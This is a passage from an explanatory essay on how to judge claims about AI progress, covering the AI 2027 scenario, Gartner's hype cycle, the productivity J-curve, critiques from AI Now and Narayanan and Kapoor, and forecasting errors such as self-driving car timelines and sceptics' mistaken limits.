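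The 2025 grades cover the part of *AI 2027* that was easiest to predict. Unlike an ordinary trend line, the scenario also claims that AI will make AI research much faster. In it, AI makes the leading company's search for better algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. METR's estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast in October 2026, although other researchers attribute more of that progress to chips. If METR's estimates are right, the scenario predicted the right kind of event but some months too early.

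The next important test is the fourfold speed-up from AI that the scenario describes for spring 2027. If the speed-up is still below twofold at the end of 2027, the scenario's explosive ending will look much less likely. A year's delay will do little to support the critics' case, though, if the speed-up has reached threefold or fourfold by then.

### The Gartner hype cycle

Since 1995, the consultancy Gartner has published a curve on which it places new technologies to judge how hyped they are. Interest starts with an innovation trigger, climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, and falls into a trough of disillusionment. Technologies that survive then move up a slope of enlightenment to a plateau of productivity, where their use becomes routine.

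Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its Hype Cycle in 2023, just past the peak in 2024 and in the trough in 2025. It also put AI agents at the peak in 2025, although most agents run on generative models, so a technology's position depends a good deal on which label Gartner chooses.

Technologies seldom follow Gartner's hype cycle. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that very few of the more than 200 technologies on them moved through the stages in order. Over 50 appeared for only one year. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never come out.

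In 2010, the researchers Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer pointed out that the curve adds together a burst of enthusiasm and a slow rise in technical maturity, although these are different quantities. It also has no agreed unit for expectations, so it is hard to say what would show that a technology had been put in the wrong place on it.

In 2024 and 2025, falling enthusiasm for AI was a poor guide to the pace of research. Commentators wrote that AI was losing its appeal, reports in late 2024 suggested that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and many users found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025. Yet progress sped up in 2024, according to Epoch AI's index.

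### Why use lags behind capability

A technology can improve quickly while its benefits seem small. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain this with the productivity J-curve, named after a line that dips before it rises. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, a company must also reorganise its work, retrain staff and clean up its data. Those efforts are an investment, but accountants mostly record their cost and not the asset they create.

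Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $20 million a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $18 million with the same payroll. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. When they finish and return to their old jobs, output reaches $23 million. Productivity appears to have jumped 28% from its low point, but the real gain over the starting level is 15%, and it took unrecorded work. The economists estimate that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

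The J-curve can become an excuse, because a wasted investment also begins with a dip. Someone who uses it to defend an AI project should give a date by which the gains will show.

Surveys suggest that many companies are still at an early stage of adopting AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but only 44% said that their organisation was scaling it up, compared with 38% a year earlier. The share using it in three or more functions rose from 51% to 56%. In a survey by Deloitte, only a quarter of respondents had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, and a company can count as a user even if only one department uses it.

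In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on such delays to argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. People and institutions set the pace of the last stage, particularly where errors are dangerous. Electric motors, for example, did little for factory productivity for about forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around them.

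Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks, because tests measure what is easy to score. The bar exam, for example, doesn't test most of what a lawyer does at work. They expect AI to change the economy gradually and people to stay in control, and they want governments to prepare for accidents and misuse in ways that would help in many possible futures.

Their account fits the software studies and the pilot surveys well, but it is less convincing as a guide to how fast AI itself will advance. A laboratory needs only its own staff to adopt a new model, and doesn't have to persuade a hospital or change a law first. Anthropic says it handed much more of its research to Claude within a few months of 2026, faster than any hospital could change. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would still apply to research that depends on slow experiments in the outside world.

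Slow adoption is weak evidence that research is slowing, because adoption affects research mainly through customer revenue. A few heavy users can pay for a great deal of research while most companies are still running trials.

### Sales talk and real progress

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, considers talk of AGI a tool for raising money and avoiding scrutiny. If AGI always seems close, investors keep paying for data centres, and governments have a reason not to interfere. The goal also seems important enough to outweigh any drawback. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has played down AI's damage to the climate by arguing that AI offers the best chance of solving climate change. It argues that warnings about AI's existential risks have a similar effect, since they also portray the systems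 as all-powerful.

The institute also complains that nobody agrees on what AGI means. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, which would make a scientific milestone depend on commercial success. The institute sees a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American programme of the 1980s that also relied on increasing computing power and missed its goals.

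These are good reasons to apply the second and third steps of the procedure to any announcement about AGI, but they don't settle whether AI is improving. A company that profits from a claim may still be right, and the institute didn't name a task that would test its remark about the "shallowness" of current models. It also objected that tests such as FrontierMath measure only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. That objection is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had previously proved this for 240. The problem had no known answer to check against, though solving it is still a long way from curing cancer.

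The Centre for Future Generations accepts much of the financial criticism. In the short answers accompanying its report, it notes that OpenAI's valuation was about 46 times its revenue, compared with 12 times for software companies generally. But it argues that technical progress is real and that AI could transform society within years. It prefers comparing AI directly with professionals over relying on benchmarks. In one study, doctors diagnosed 74% of written cases correctly without AI and 76% with it, while AI alone diagnosed 90% correctly.

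The centre also argues that people should look at what AI does best rather than at its silliest mistakes. A research team can use a system only for what it does well, so AI could speed up science without being good at everything. This works when someone can easily check the results, but less well when an agent acts alone, because one silly mistake can spoil the whole task.

Some of the centre's own evidence deserves the same caution. In written medical cases, someone has already selected the relevant facts, which a doctor seeing a patient has to find. The centre's figure for falling prices, 99% in 18 months, came from an OpenAI employee. It also relied on a study of AI in materials research that MIT publicly disowned in May 2025. These problems don't overturn the centre's main conclusion, which later results have mostly supported, but even a careful report can repeat hype from its sources.

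### Errors in both directions

Self-driving cars are a well-known example of AI taking longer than predicted. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing services by 2021, but in 2022 it withdrew its support from the company developing the technology, Argo AI, which then closed.

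These forecasts underestimated the work needed to turn a successful demonstration into a dependable service. A car that handles 99.9% of miles without trouble still fails once every thousand miles, or about once a month for an average American driver. Removing the driver requires a system that copes with rare events, and each further reduction in failures takes new work. The same applies to an AI agent that does well on most tasks but needs someone to watch for the occasional disaster.

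The people who then dismissed driverless taxis were also wrong. By spring 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. The promised dates were several years too early, and the service spread from one city to the next much more slowly than promised.

Sceptics of language models have often mistaken a current failure for a permanent limit. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly within about a year. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, five months before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Marcus was right that the models would keep inventing facts, which they still do four years later. But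 many readers took his title as a forecast about progress in general, and that forecast was wrong.

ARC Prize handled its own error better. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its researchers expected AI to need many more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, even when it eventually won, so they designed the test to count moves. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had been wrong.
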